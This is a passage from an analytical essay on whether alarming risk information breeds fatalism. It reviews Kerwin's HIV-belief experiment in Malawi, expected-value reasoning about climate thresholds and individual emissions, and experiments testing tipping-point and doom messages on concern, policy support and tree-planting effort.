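Kerwin tested the idea in Zomba, a district in southern Malawi, in the second half of 2012. According to his World Bank blog post, *People think it's easy to contract HIV. That's a good thing, right?*, the median person there believed that one unprotected act with an infected partner was certain to transmit the virus. The real figure is about one in a thousand. Schools had encouraged the error. The only mention of the transmission rate in the secondary-school textbooks was a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

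The experiment, which Kerwin (2022) reports in the later version of *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, covered 70 villages. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 sexually active adults aged 18 to 49 and found 1,292 of them again one to four months later. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, interviewers ended the first interview with a short script, telling people that someone who has regular unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. At the second interview, people in the control villages, who had not been given this information, put the risk of a single act with an infected partner at 74% on average. The script lowered that estimate by almost 40 percentage points in the villages that received it.

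On average, people who heard the good news had 11% more sex, or roughly one extra act every six weeks, as we would expect if people always respond to danger with caution. But Kerwin had also asked everyone beforehand how likely they were to catch HIV from one unprotected act with an attractive local person, and he divided the sample into ten groups by their answers. The good news raised sexual activity or had no clear effect in the nine groups with lower estimates, but cut it by 49% in the group with the highest estimates.

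That group contained 112 people. Those who heard nothing went from 1.9 acts a week to 2.6 between the interviews, while those who heard the script went from 1.7 to 0.9. Those who heard the script were also about 25 percentage points more likely to report having had an HIV test since the first interview. That makes sense if they had been sure they had HIV and now thought they might still be healthy.

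So about one person in ten responded fatalistically. The figure is rough because Kerwin chose to divide the sample into tenths, though the same pattern appeared with five, fifteen or twenty groups. His earlier analysis estimated a smooth curve, and there the response changed direction at an initial risk belief of about 75%.

Such a high turning point is hard to reconcile with the theory. A sexually active adult can easily have 20 risky acts ahead, and for such a person the formula puts the turning point below 5%. The median estimate of the risk from one act with a random partner was around 40%. By the formula, fatalism should have been common in Zomba, but it was rare, and most people with alarming beliefs about HIV did not give up. Part of the gap may come from couples, since repeated acts with the same partner are not separate risks, and sex with an uninfected, faithful partner carries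 no risk. Kerwin suggests that people may instead use a cruder rule, under which they are safe up to some number of exposures and certain to be infected beyond it.

There are other reasons for caution about the result:

- Villages received the script at random, but people's initial beliefs were not random. Those with the highest estimates were older and had been sexually active for longer, so they may have responded differently for some other reason. The pattern survived when Kerwin adjusted for such differences.
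- Within the group of 112, those who heard the script had had more sexual partners than the others.
- People reported their own sexual activity, and they may have told interviewers what they thought was proper.
- The evidence on the mechanism is mixed. Fatalism was nearly three times as strong among people who had been more sexually active, as the theory predicts. The 2018 analysis also found it stronger among people who thought they might have HIV, but in the 2022 analysis that difference could easily be due to chance.

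The experiment also tested only the effect of lowering people's estimates, which made the most frightened more careful. Kerwin infers that raising estimates would make some people less careful. The model implies this, but the experiment did not test it. Kerwin cites some supporting evidence from the economist Erick Gong, who found that people who learned from a test that they had HIV went on to have more unprotected sex, while those who had expected to be infected but tested negative had less.

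Learning the true HIV transmission rate made most people slightly less careful and a few people, the fatalists, much more careful. Kerwin argues that the few could matter more, because a small number of people with many partners spread much of the HIV. He admits that it is unclear whether the fatalists are those people, since they were not having significantly more sex than others when the study began. He recommends that health campaigns at least say the transmission rate is below 100%. In his blog post, he also argues on ethical grounds that people should have the facts they need for their own decisions unless there is a compelling case for withholding them.

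### Pessimism about survival, and other explanations

A later Malawian experiment changed people's behaviour in ways that could easily be mistaken for the end of fatalism. Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020) studied adults aged 45 and over, who tended to be too pessimistic about how long people live. After receiving accurate information about survival, they took fewer sexual risks over the following year and invested more in their farms. Ciancio and colleagues think the participants' sexual behaviour changed mainly because sex seemed more dangerous, rather than because they now saw a future worth protecting. The participants now expected people with HIV to live longer, which meant that more of their potential partners would be infected.

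Purcell, Kohler and colleagues (2024) followed the same people for longer in *Mortality risk information and health-seeking behavior during an epidemic*. Before the intervention in 2017, participants had given a healthy person of their age a 70% chance of surviving another five years, when the real figure was about 85%. By 2022, among the 1,302 original participants the researchers interviewed, those who had received the information were 7.5 percentage points more likely to have had a COVID-19 vaccination than those who had not. The information could not have been tailored to COVID-19, which did not yet exist in 2017.

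Purcell and colleagues think the information also brought people into contact with clinics and gave them more faith in modern medicine, so the 7.5 points do not measure fatalism either. Still, one mechanism they discuss applies well beyond vaccines. Protecting oneself takes money or effort now and helps only those who are alive later, so a person who expects to die soon of one thing has less reason to guard against another. The student who stops saving for a pension because she expects society to collapse is reasoning the same way. If climate warnings persuade people that collapse will come early, those people could take less care of their health or savings as well as the climate, although neither Malawian study tested that.

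### Fatalism about COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Jesper Akesson and colleagues ran a more direct test, published as *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). They recruited 3,610 people online in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw a high expert estimate of how many people each infected person would infect, another saw a low expert estimate, and a control group saw neither. Most participants initially thought the virus was far more infectious than experts did, and the estimates partly corrected them.

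The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others. Akesson and colleagues called this the fatalism effect. Unlike in Malawi, the average response was fatalistic. But Kerwin points out that they did not find the pattern his model predicts, in which people with moderate beliefs become more careful and only those with the most extreme beliefs give up. The experiment therefore has no figure comparable to Kerwin's one in ten. It also measured what people said they would do, at a time when governments were telling everybody to stay at home.

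Even people who were right to expect that they would eventually catch the virus had a reason to put it off. Those who first caught it in 2021 often had a vaccine by then, and their doctors knew more about treating it. The formula leaves this out because it includes only whether someone is infected, not when. The same omission would mislead people about the loss of an ice sheet, where delay also helps.

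### One climate threshold or many

Suppose first that all the harm from climate change came from a single threshold, known to lie at exactly 1.5 °C, and that crossing it permanently would destroy 100 units of whatever people value. Cutting emissions could be worth an enormous effort before the crossing but would achieve nothing afterwards, because the loss would be the same at 1.6 °C as at 4 °C. Someone who believed this would then be right to stop paying for mitigation and spend the money on adaptation or something else entirely.

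Now divide the 100 units among ten losses of 10 units each, with thresholds spread evenly between 1 and 5 °C. Ten thresholds in four degrees make 2.5 thresholds per degree, or a quarter of a threshold for each tenth of a degree. Each 0.1 °C of warming that people avoid therefore saves, on average,

10 units × 0.25 = 2.5 units

| Reduction in lasting warming | Units saved with one known threshold at 1.5 °C | Average units saved with ten thresholds |
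|---|---|---|
| From 1.6 to 1.4 °C | 100 | 5 |
| From 2.6 to 2.5 °C | 0 | 2.5 |
| From 2.6 to 1.8 °C | 0 | 20 |
| From 3.6 to 3.5 °C | 0 | 2.5 |

At 2.6 °C of warming, roughly where current policies lead, the world with ten thresholds has lost about 40 units. That is a disaster, but people who give up at that point risk losing the remaining 60.

Even with a single threshold, giving up makes sense only if people know where it is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 5 °C of warming, and nobody can tell whether the world has crossed it. Each 0.1 °C avoided then has a 2.5% chance of preventing the entire loss of 100 units, an average benefit of 2.5 units, as before. Only proof that the world had already crossed the threshold would reduce that benefit to zero, and no such proof exists yet for the great ice sheets.

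Climate change differs from HIV most clearly for someone who expects governments to break their promises. To her, future emissions from other countries are like the condoms that are going to break, because they will happen whatever she does. In the HIV model, every such exposure makes further care less useful. In the example with ten thresholds, however, avoiding the next tenth of a degree still saves 2.5 units even if other countries push warming from 2.6 to 3.6 °C. Her pessimism about governments makes the future look worse, but a given cut in emissions would save just as much until warming approaches 5 °C and there is little left to lose.

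Real thresholds are less evenly spread. Six of the ten central estimates for the tipping elements described earlier are at or below 2 °C, so if those estimates were exact, tipping points would give people more reason to prevent warming up to 2 °C than warming just beyond it. But the estimates have wide ranges, so the risk rises more gradually. Heatwaves, crop losses and gradual sea-level rise also get worse with each tenth of a degree, whether or not anything tips.

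### Which beliefs would justify giving up on the climate

A person could reasonably give up on cutting emissions if she believed that nearly everything she cares about depends on one threshold, and that the world has passed it or certainly will. She would also have to believe that warming beyond it would do little to worsen the harm or bring it sooner.

For the climate as a whole these beliefs are false or unsupported. Tipping elements have different thresholds, and although a cascade could make the lowest one decisive, suspecting a cascade is not enough to justify fatalism. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to the idea that an unstoppable cascade has already settled everything, and 10% to the ten separate thresholds. For her, each 0.1 °C avoided is worth

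0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 units

She has reason to do less than someone who rejects the cascade. She might sensibly refuse the most expensive measures, but she has no reason to refuse cheap ones. Rational fatalism is usually a matter of degree, and doing nothing at all is reasonable only for someone who is nearly certain.

The beliefs are much closer to the truth in some cases. A warm-water coral reef fits Kerwin's conditions fairly well. It can tip, it may not recover on any timescale that matters to the people living nearby, and for a while nobody may be able to tell whether it has passed the point of no return. Since reefs will very probably tip even at 1.5 °C, a fishing village could reasonably stop counting on emissions cuts to save its reef, and put its effort into limiting overfishing or finding other work. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that emissions cuts can't help protect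 the Greenland ice sheet or the wheat harvest.

The formula shows why this is a mistake. Take three separate harms of equal size, with n = 20 and risks of 50%, 5% and 0.1% per exposure. The first harm is practically certain, so avoiding one exposure does almost nothing to prevent it, but it cuts the chance of the second by 1.8 percentage points and of the third by 0.1. Someone who considers only the most likely harm sees no point in being careful, even though almost all the benefit of care comes from reducing the other two risks.

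### Is one person's share too small to matter?

Someone can accept all of this and still object that her own emissions are negligible. This objection doesn't depend on how late it is. It would have been just as strong in 1990, when most of the thresholds were still far off, and it would still apply if scientists found that no ice sheet could tip.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave a well-known version of this argument in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He imagines driving a car that burns a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. The same floods and heatwaves will happen whether he drives or stays at home. He finds no sound principle that forbids the drive, though he thinks governments have to act on climate change and citizens should press them to.

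It is true that the effect is tiny. The IPCC's best estimate is that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45 °C. If replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump saves 40 tonnes over the life of the pump, it prevents

40 × 0.45 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.000000000018 °C

No instrument could detect that. But the total harm is enormous, so even a tiny share of it can be worth something. In the example with ten thresholds, a whole degree is worth 25 units. If each unit stands for a trillion dollars of damage, all ten losses together cost somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, and the heat pump prevents about $450 of damage on average.

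Thresholds do not change that average, only how it comes about. Any given heat pump will almost certainly make no difference to whether an ice sheet tips, but there is a minute chance that it will decide the outcome. The philosopher Shelly Kagan and others have answered the negligible-share objection this way. Sinnott-Armstrong's drive probably harms nobody, but its expected harm is not zero, because it has a very small chance of causing a very large loss.

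The trillion dollars is an invented figure, and a different one could change the $450 to $45 or $4,500. Whether the heat pump is worth buying for the climate's sake depends on that figure and on how much more it costs than a boiler. It may not be, but that would show the buyer that a heat pump is an expensive way to reduce emissions, not that her emissions don't matter.

For someone who cares only about her own losses, the objection is correct. The $450 is spread over some eight billion people, so her share is far less than a cent. Everyone else is in the same position, and they may all end up worse off than if everyone had cut emissions, which is why the incentives of groups matter. But she would have had the same selfish reason to do nothing before any threshold was crossed, so she is giving the wrong reason if she says she stopped because it is too late.

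Countries have a weaker case for calling their emissions negligible. Suppose a country produces 1% of the emissions that would take warming from 1.4 to 2.6 °C. Its share of that warming is 0.012 °C, or 0.3 units, which on the same assumptions would cause $300 billion of damage. A hundred countries of that size would produce all of those emissions, so if each made no cuts because its share was small, emissions would not fall at all.

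A person who finds her heat pump discouraging could also consider campaigning. By the same calculation, if her campaigning has a one-in-a-million chance of getting such a country to cut those emissions by a tenth, it prevents $30,000 of damage on average, almost seventy times as much as the heat pump.

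## Experiments on tipping-point messages

A warning can discourage someone from cutting emissions only if it changes their beliefs, for example about how much harm the cuts can still prevent. Few researchers have tested whether warnings about climate tipping points change such beliefs. The evidence consists of two randomised experiments on the warnings, a third on the wording of the term "tipping point", and surveys, audience studies and focus groups.

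### What people know about tipping points

In autumn 2022 Nadeau and colleagues asked 851 Norwegian adults how well they knew the term "climate tipping points" and, without defining it, asked those who had some familiarity with it for an example. Only 13% gave a correct example or feature, and 29% had never heard of the term. Of the 82 examples the researchers counted, 71 involved melting ice or thawing permafrost, and only one was about coral reefs, which have the lowest estimated threshold.

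Even 13% may be too high, because some of the answers that counted as good knowledge confuse a single threshold with a point of no return for the whole climate. Nadeau and colleagues gave credit to a person who wrote that a tipping point comes when it is "too late to do something that can stop the climate crisis". They also gave credit to a sceptic who had evidently noticed missed deadlines like Hansen's and wrote that the point "moves in step with all the predictions that fail".

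The British seem better informed, but they had an easier test. Bellamy (2023), in *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, showed a representative sample of 1,773 people a list of ten tipping points and asked which they had heard of. More than half recognised the loss of Arctic sea ice (58%) and the dieback of the Amazon (54%), but only 20% recognised the slowdown of the Atlantic circulation. A quarter had heard of none of the ten. Armstrong McKay and colleagues now believe that Arctic sea ice loss, the best known of the ten, has no tipping point.

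Bellamy also asked how effectively humanity would respond. About 29% expected an effective response to climate change in general, but only 20% expected one to tipping points. Kopp and colleagues cite this extra doubt against the term. However, most of this gap reflected uncertainty rather than pessimism. The share who said they did not know was five percentage points higher for tipping points, while the share expecting an ineffective response was only three points higher (49% against 46%).

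As far as one can tell from the totals, people who doubted that humanity would succeed still wanted it to try. Majorities supported all six responses in the survey, from energy efficiency (83%) to cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight (56%). But everyone in the survey had read about the same tipping points, so it cannot show whether reading about them caused any of the doubt. An earlier survey by Bellamy and Hulme, of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, has the same limitation. Many of them talked about abrupt climate change in terms of helplessness and the collapse of society, but they might have talked about gradual warming in much the same way.

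### Abrupt change compared with gradual change

Formanski and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment in Germany in the summer of 2020. They randomly assigned 381 people to four groups, then asked them how likely abrupt climate changes would be if emissions did not fall.

| Group | What people saw | Average rating of how likely abrupt change is (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping-point message | Warming will pass thresholds and cause abrupt changes; a curve that gets steeper | 5.57 |
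| Gradual message | Temperatures will rise constantly; a straight line | 4.81 |
| General warning | Basic facts about climate change, without a forecast or graph | 4.49 |
| No message | Nothing | 4.79 |

People who read the tipping-point message thought abrupt change was more likely than people who read the gradual message did, with an effect size of 0.54. But they did not see climate change as a greater risk. Average risk ratings were almost the same in all four groups, and the researchers calculated that the data were about 81 times more likely if the messages made no difference to these ratings than if they made some. The tipping-point message also did not change people's feelings about climate change or how catastrophic they thought it would be.

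Critics of alarm would ask whether the message made people feel helpless. Formanski and colleagues asked about control and again found no difference, but their question was a poor test of fatalism. They asked how much control people would have over climate change if emissions were *not* reduced. People could answer "none" whether they thought emissions cuts would work well or be useless, and the average answer was only 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

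Their questions about efficacy were better. One asked how far people can jointly prevent the harm from climate change, which is a direct measure of collective efficacy. Neither collective efficacy nor self-efficacy differed reliably between the groups. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of an effect size near zero is roughly

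SE ≈ √(2/n)

With about 95 people per group, the standard error is 0.145, so the margin of error is about ±0.28. If the tipping-point message had lowered efficacy by 0.2, the researchers could easily have missed it.

The researchers also measured something close to behaviour by letting participants enter a draw for a €50 voucher and promise part of it to an environmental organisation if they won. People who had read either the tipping-point message or the gradual one promised about €7 more on average than people who had read nothing, and the two messages were equally effective.

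This €7 has become a small piece of evidence that climate warnings prompt action, but it is fragile. Neither of the two differences would survive a strict correction for the six possible pairwise comparisons among the four groups, and neither message raised significantly more than the general warning. The donations count against the idea that reading about tipping points makes people give up immediately, but they don't support the hope that tipping points move people more than gradual warming does.

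### The Norwegian experiment

Nadeau and colleagues used a longer text and a larger sample. They tested their 851 participants' knowledge, then gave each participant one of two articles that took two or three minutes to read. Both articles warned of dramatic consequences if warming exceeded 1.5 °C, and both mentioned Greenland, the Amazon and the Gulf Stream. Only one article explained tipping points, including that such changes cannot be undone and that one may trigger another. Participants rated three statements before and after reading.

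| Share who completely agreed | Tipping-point article: before → after | General article: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The climate crisis is a serious problem | 48% → 51% | 46% → 47% |
| I am personally concerned about it | 23% → 32% | 19% → 25% |
| We must act quickly to prevent the worst | 39% → 44% | 39% → 44% |

The researchers based their main result on the second statement. They scored answers from 1 for complete agreement to 5 for complete disagreement, so a lower average means more concern. The average fell from 2.46 to 2.37 among readers of the tipping-point article and stayed at 2.54 among readers of the general one. The extra change that goes with the tipping-point article is therefore

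(2.46 − 2.37) − (2.54 − 2.54) = 0.09 points

on a five-point scale. Nadeau and colleagues report an effect size of 0.14 for the difference after reading, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.27. But about half of that difference was there before anyone had read anything. When they allowed for people's earlier answers, the effect shrank to 0.08. If it is real, a randomly chosen reader of the tipping-point article would be more concerned than a randomly chosen reader of the general article about 52% of the time.

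The article mostly made people who were already fairly concerned agree completely that they were concerned. The total share who agreed at all rose only from 59% to 61%. The third statement, "we must act quickly", is more informative for the debate about alarm than the second. Lenton and others hoped that tipping points would convince people of the need to act soon, but agreement with this statement rose just as much among people who had read nothing about tipping points. It may have risen because everyone had just read about climate change, or because they were answering the question a second time.

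Nadeau and colleagues found that explaining tipping points made people very little more concerned. They did not ask whether people thought action would work, or give them anything to do, so their experiment cannot show whether the explanation also made people more fatalistic.

### *The Day After Tomorrow* and a negotiation game

Long before these experiments, the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (May 2004) showed a tipping point to a much larger audience. In it, global warming shuts down the Atlantic circulation and brings on an ice age within days. Nobody can stop it, and the survivors flee south.

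In *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed filmgoers in Britain about *The Day After Tomorrow*. According to Bellamy, the 404 people in the study became more concerned about climate change after seeing the film, but thought abrupt changes less likely and further off. Filmgoers in Germany also thought climate change less probable after seeing it, yet were more willing to act or to demand that politicians act. In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) found more concern among people who had seen the film than among those who had not.

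In Witte's model, people who think a danger less likely after a frightening message may be controlling their fear through denial. But someone who is denying a danger should not also become more willing to act on it, and the film, like *The Day After* two decades earlier, made people say they would do more. A simpler explanation is that the film was absurd. Viewers who saw New York freeze solid in an afternoon could reasonably conclude that nothing like that would happen and still be reminded that they worried about the climate.

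These studies provide little evidence of how long such effects last, and later research on the film's audiences found inconsistent results. People also choose which films to watch, so Americans who paid to see a climate disaster film in 2004 may already have been more worried about climate change than those who didn't.

Lisette van Beek and colleagues (2022) tried a more demanding way of teaching people about tipping points, a game called "Tipping Point Negotiations" in which scientists and observers from non-governmental organisations played climate negotiators. The players agreed on a response to warming and then imagined the future that followed from it. Nadeau and colleagues report that the players' survey answers did not change significantly, possibly because they were already very concerned. The players' comments suggested that they had come to see tipping points as closer and more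 serious. However, people who attend climate negotiations are an unusual audience, and few members of the public will ever play such a game.

### Changing the words

If people react weakly to tipping points because they do not understand the term, clearer wording might help. *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 285 people, most of them students. Half read eight sentences containing IPCC terms, and the other half read versions based on recommendations that Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues had made after interviewing 20 members of the public about the terms.

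The original sentence said that the level of climate change that would trigger tipping points remains uncertain. The new version used the phrase "tipping points where it is too late to stop climate change". People who read it found the term easier to understand and defined it more accurately (effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.33). But the new wording is wrong about the climate, because passing the threshold for coral reefs, or even for Greenland, does not make it too late to stop climate change. The revision therefore explains the term using the same belief that critics fear readers will pick up by accident.

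If hearing that tipping points make it "too late" discouraged people, those who read the new wording should have been less willing to live sustainably. Their intentions averaged 5.33 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.18 for the others. The difference is small (0.13) and could easily be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the wording discouraged people. This is weak evidence, because the reworded sentence was only one of eight and presented the threshold as uncertain, and participants rated their intentions once, after reading all eight.

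Some people associate tipping points with being "too late" without being prompted. *An Up-HILL Battle*, a 2026 preprint by Macneill, Martin and colleagues, describes four focus groups with 29 employees of the Met Office, Britain's weather service. When the facilitators asked what "tipping point" meant, the most common answers were "point of no return" and "irreversible". When asked to pick a picture that went with the term, three people chose clocks to suggest that time was running out. Twenty-five of the 29 chose a picture or gave an explanation with a clearly negative tone.

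One participant worried that dramatic language would leave people "paralysed", but this was a guess about how others would react, like those *Nature*'s editors made twenty years earlier. The focus groups are better evidence of how people understand the terms. Participants objected when they learned that the IPCC calls a change "irreversible" if recovery takes much longer than the period of interest, which may be a century. They had thought the word meant that the change could never be reversed. Macneill and colleagues now advise Met Office staff to state the timescale, to say which part of the Earth system they mean, and to consider "hard to reverse" instead. This advice would correct the misunderstanding in the Norwegian answers, but nobody has yet tested whether it changes what people do.

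### Why the effects are so small

In all the experiments, talking about tipping points increased concern about climate change only slightly or not at all. Macneill and colleagues say there is no evidence that it makes people see climate change as a greater risk, which slightly overstates the case because the Norwegian experiment found a small increase in concern. Researchers have offered several explanations for the weak effect.

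Formanski and colleagues suspect that their materials were too weak. They used a short paragraph and an abstract graph with no dates, mentioned no particular ice sheet or forest, and left out irreversibility, which may be what worries people most about tipping points. The Norwegian article had none of these weaknesses except that it lacked dates for individual tipping points, and it still had hardly any effect. A better text might do more, but the article was already longer and more explicit than what most people take in from a news headline.

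A second possibility is that the audiences were already as worried as they could be. This fits the German participants, largely educated women, who rated their bad feelings about climate change at 6.3 out of 7. It also fits the players of van Beek's game. It does not fit the Norwegian participants. Before reading anything, only about one in five of them completely agreed that they were personally concerned, and nearly as many disagreed. The Norwegians mostly did not become more worried, although they had plenty of room to.

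Nadeau and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the concept is too unfamiliar for a short text to teach. Yet Formanski's participants learned that abrupt change was more likely, and Reinsberg's understood the term better after reading the message, but in both cases their concern or intentions stayed much the same. Unfamiliarity may still explain part of the result, since people can accept that a change will be abrupt without any idea of what it would mean for their own town.

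The results may also depend on the choice of comparison text. Both experiments mainly compared a text about tipping points with another frightening text. The German gradual message warned that climate change might exceed what human civilisation can adapt to, and the Norwegian general article described landslides and trouble importing food. Adding a threshold to such a message may make little difference, just as Tannenbaum and colleagues found that very frightening messages persuade no better than moderately frightening ones. If so, the experiments show only that someone who has just read that civilisation is at risk does not become much more alarmed on learning that the damage may come suddenly. But this cannot fully explain the German result, because people who had read nothing rated the risk about as high as everyone else.

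The small effects give little support to either side's prediction. Lenton and colleagues expected that learning about thresholds would rid people of a false sense of security, but there is little evidence that it did. Critics expected the same knowledge to weaken people's belief that action can help. The one experiment that measured efficacy beliefs found no such decline, though it could have missed a small one.

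### No study has said that a threshold is already behind us

With one exception, these results come from messages in which people could still avoid the tipping point. Formanski's participants read about what would happen if emissions stayed at their present level. The Norwegian article said that many tipping points could be reached "if we do not act now", and that choices over the next five to ten years would have a major impact. Reinsberg's sentence left the threshold's position uncertain, and Bellamy asked people which tipping points they thought likely to be crossed. The exception, *The Day After Tomorrow*, showed a threshold that people had already crossed, but its audience knew it was fiction.

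None of these studies, then, has tested a message that a real threshold has already been crossed, although the two sides disagree most about that case. People who hear such a message lose the reason to hurry that a warning would have given them, at least for that part of the climate, and have to work out for themselves whether anything else can still be saved. Other experiments have tested messages that it is too late to turn climate change around, but those messages were general and did not mention a tipping point.

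Two unfinished or unpublished projects address hopelessness more directly. In *The Effects of Communication about Climate Tipping Points on Collective Climate Action*, Cole and Constantino (2023) registered a plan to show people a factual mock news article and then measure their emotions, their personal and collective efficacy, their support for climate policy and their behaviour. They do not appear to have published any results. In the plan, they describe the world as likely to pass the tipping points of Greenland, West Antarctica and the Amazon soon, so the experiment may not have told people that any tipping point had already been passed. *Climate Tipping Points and Climate Anxiety*, a paper on the programme of a sociology conference in August 2026, examines whether news about tipping points makes people hopeless or cynical. Its abstract gives no findings.

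Researchers could now run an honest test using coral reefs. They could tell one group that reefs are close to their tipping point and another that reefs have probably passed it, as the central estimates imply. A third group could read the second group's message plus an account of what emissions cuts can still save, and a fourth could read about reefs with no mention of thresholds. Afterwards, the most useful question would be whether cutting emissions can still protect something other than reefs, such as the Greenland ice sheet. People who had inferred from the loss of the reefs that everything was lost would say no. The researchers would also have to offer everyone a real chance to act, since people's actions may differ from their answers.

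Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 16/d²

people in each. For an effect of 0.14, the larger of the two Norwegian figures, that is about 800 people per group, or some 3,200 for all four. The German experiment had fewer than 100 per group. Newspapers have already run an uncontrolled version of the test on a far larger scale, when they announced in October 2025 that the planet had passed its first tipping point, but they had no comparison group of readers who did not see the news.

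## Doom and hope messages tested on behaviour

Most of the experiments on tipping-point messages measured what people said about climate change. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so researchers need a more demanding task to test whether frightening news makes people give up. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, gave such a task to 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared eleven ways of communicating about climate change, including one that deliberately emphasized doom.

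### The doom message and the tree-planting task

The experiment was a megastudy, which tests many messages at once on the same outcomes and against the same control group. The researchers asked behavioural scientists around the world for ideas, received 36 proposals and chose eleven. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly assigned each participant to one of the eleven or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

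People in the doom group rated how anxious, hopeful or helpless they felt about climate change before and after reading a text with pictures. It said that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Much of the wording closely follows the opening of the *New York* magazine article that prompted Mann to call doomsday scenarios as harmful as denial, so the experiment comes close to testing his own example. The passages that Vlasceanu and colleagues quote warn of what could happen but do not say that it is too late to prevent it.

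Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport. They also said whether they would share a post on social media about how leaving meat and dairy out of two meals in three could cut food-related emissions by 60%.

In the difficult final task, each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight. Participants could stop whenever they liked.

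The intervals in the table have a 94% chance of containing the true effect.

| Outcome | Largest gain from any message | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Disasters close to home: 2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9) | No reliable change |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing a letter to a child to read as an adult: 2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2) | No reliable change on average |
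| Willingness to share the post | Doom: 12.1% (9.8 to 14.6) | The largest gain |
| Trees planted (0–8) | None | Fewer trees |

Campaigners who rely on alarm can point to the sharing, and their critics can point to the trees.

### How much the missing trees prove

With about 5,000 people in each group, even a tiny difference shows up. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analysed most of the same data and report a standard deviation of about 3.4 trees. The margin of error for the difference between two groups is therefore roughly

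1.96 × 3.4 × √(2/5,000) ≈ 0.13 trees

People planted about five trees on average, so a drop of an eighth of a tree would be large enough to detect. Vlasceanu and colleagues show the drop after the doom message in a chart but give no figure for it in their text. They report that 53.1% of the control group finished all eight pages, compared with 50.7% of the whole sample. The control group made up about a twelfth of the sample, so about 50.5% of the people who saw any of the eleven messages must have finished. Most people worked about as hard as they would have without a message.

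Three other messages also seemed to reduce tree planting, which is a bigger problem for the idea that despair was to blame. One described disasters close to home, which might well discourage people. But another was the letter to a child, in which people wrote about what they were doing to leave a habitable planet. The third was a cheerful flier saying that most of their compatriots were cutting their carbon footprints and inviting them to join in. Helplessness is unlikely to explain the flier's effect.

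A simpler explanation is that people ran out of time. The messages that reduced tree planting took the longest to get through, and the tree-planting task came at the end of a survey that was supposed to take 15 minutes. Someone who had just spent several minutes on a letter may have had little time left for the trees. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had spent on each message, five of the other messages appeared to increase tree planting. But some of the drops remained, so time may not explain everything. The adjustment can also mislead, because people who read slowly may be more conscientious than people who skim.

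The task was also better at detecting discouragement than encouragement. More than half of the control group planted all eight trees, so no message could have made people like them plant more.

The experiment may have missed some discouragement because the researchers analysed only people who completed the survey, passed two attention checks and solved a practice page. That left 59,440 of the 83,927 who reached the end, and excluded anyone who quit the survey because they found the doom text too bleak.

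The result is good evidence that this doom message did not make people work harder for the climate, but weak evidence that it led them to give up.

In *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, Spampatti and Doell looked more directly for helplessness among the 5,167 people who read the doom text. The text made them angrier, more anxious, more depressed, more afraid and guiltier, and it reduced both hope and indifference. People who felt more negative emotion afterwards scored higher on every outcome, including the behavioural task. Low scores were associated mainly with indifference, and much less with helplessness.

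This counts against the idea that doom messages make people give up, as inescapable shocks did to Seligman's dogs. But Spampatti and Doell were comparing people who had all read the same text, and the readers it upset most had probably cared more about the climate beforehand. The text could have slightly reduced everyone's effort even though the most upset readers planted the most trees.

### Doom and political division

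Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues also broke down the average effect on policy support by ideology, dividing the participants in each country into a more liberal and a more conservative half. Doom messages reduced policy support among conservatives and did not reliably change it among liberals. The difference between the two effects was 1.74 points on the 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.33, so the true difference may be very small.

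Vlasceanu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped people by how firmly they initially believed in climate change. The doom message lowered policy support among sceptics and people who were unsure, but it made even sceptics more willing to share the post.

In the control group, conservatives planted 5.09 trees on average and liberals 5.02, a difference well within the range of chance, even though conservatives believed less in the problem. Evidently many people will do a small job for the environment without being convinced that there is an emergency, so raising alarm may be a roundabout way to get such jobs done.

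### Why sharing, policy support and effort diverge

Sharing a post takes one click, and people in the megastudy only had to say they were willing to do it. They could agree without believing that the post would achieve anything, and some may simply have wanted to talk about the threats they had just read about. But the post was about how to cut emissions, and more people were willing to share it after reading the bleakest text in the experiment. That would be surprising if the text had convinced them that cutting emissions was pointless.

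Supporting a policy is different because it does not require people to believe that their own actions matter. A woman may think that her heat pump is useless unless millions of others buy one, and therefore want a law that gets them to. A message that made people doubt the value of their own efforts could thus leave their support for a carbon tax intact. But it can annoy people who already dislike the tax. In Witte's model, some frightened people decide that whoever sent the warning is trying to manipulate them, and a conservative who reads a frightening message and is then asked about taxes on meat and flights has some reason to suspect this.

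Effort costs time, and the person making it may reasonably ask what it achieves. Eight trees are not much against "terrors".

Vlasceanu and colleagues also checked whether people who had agreed to share the post then made less effort because they felt they had already done their bit. In every group, those willing to share planted more trees than those who were not. Nothing in the data supports the idea that sharing replaced effort, but the result does not completely rule it out, since keen people tend to do more of both.

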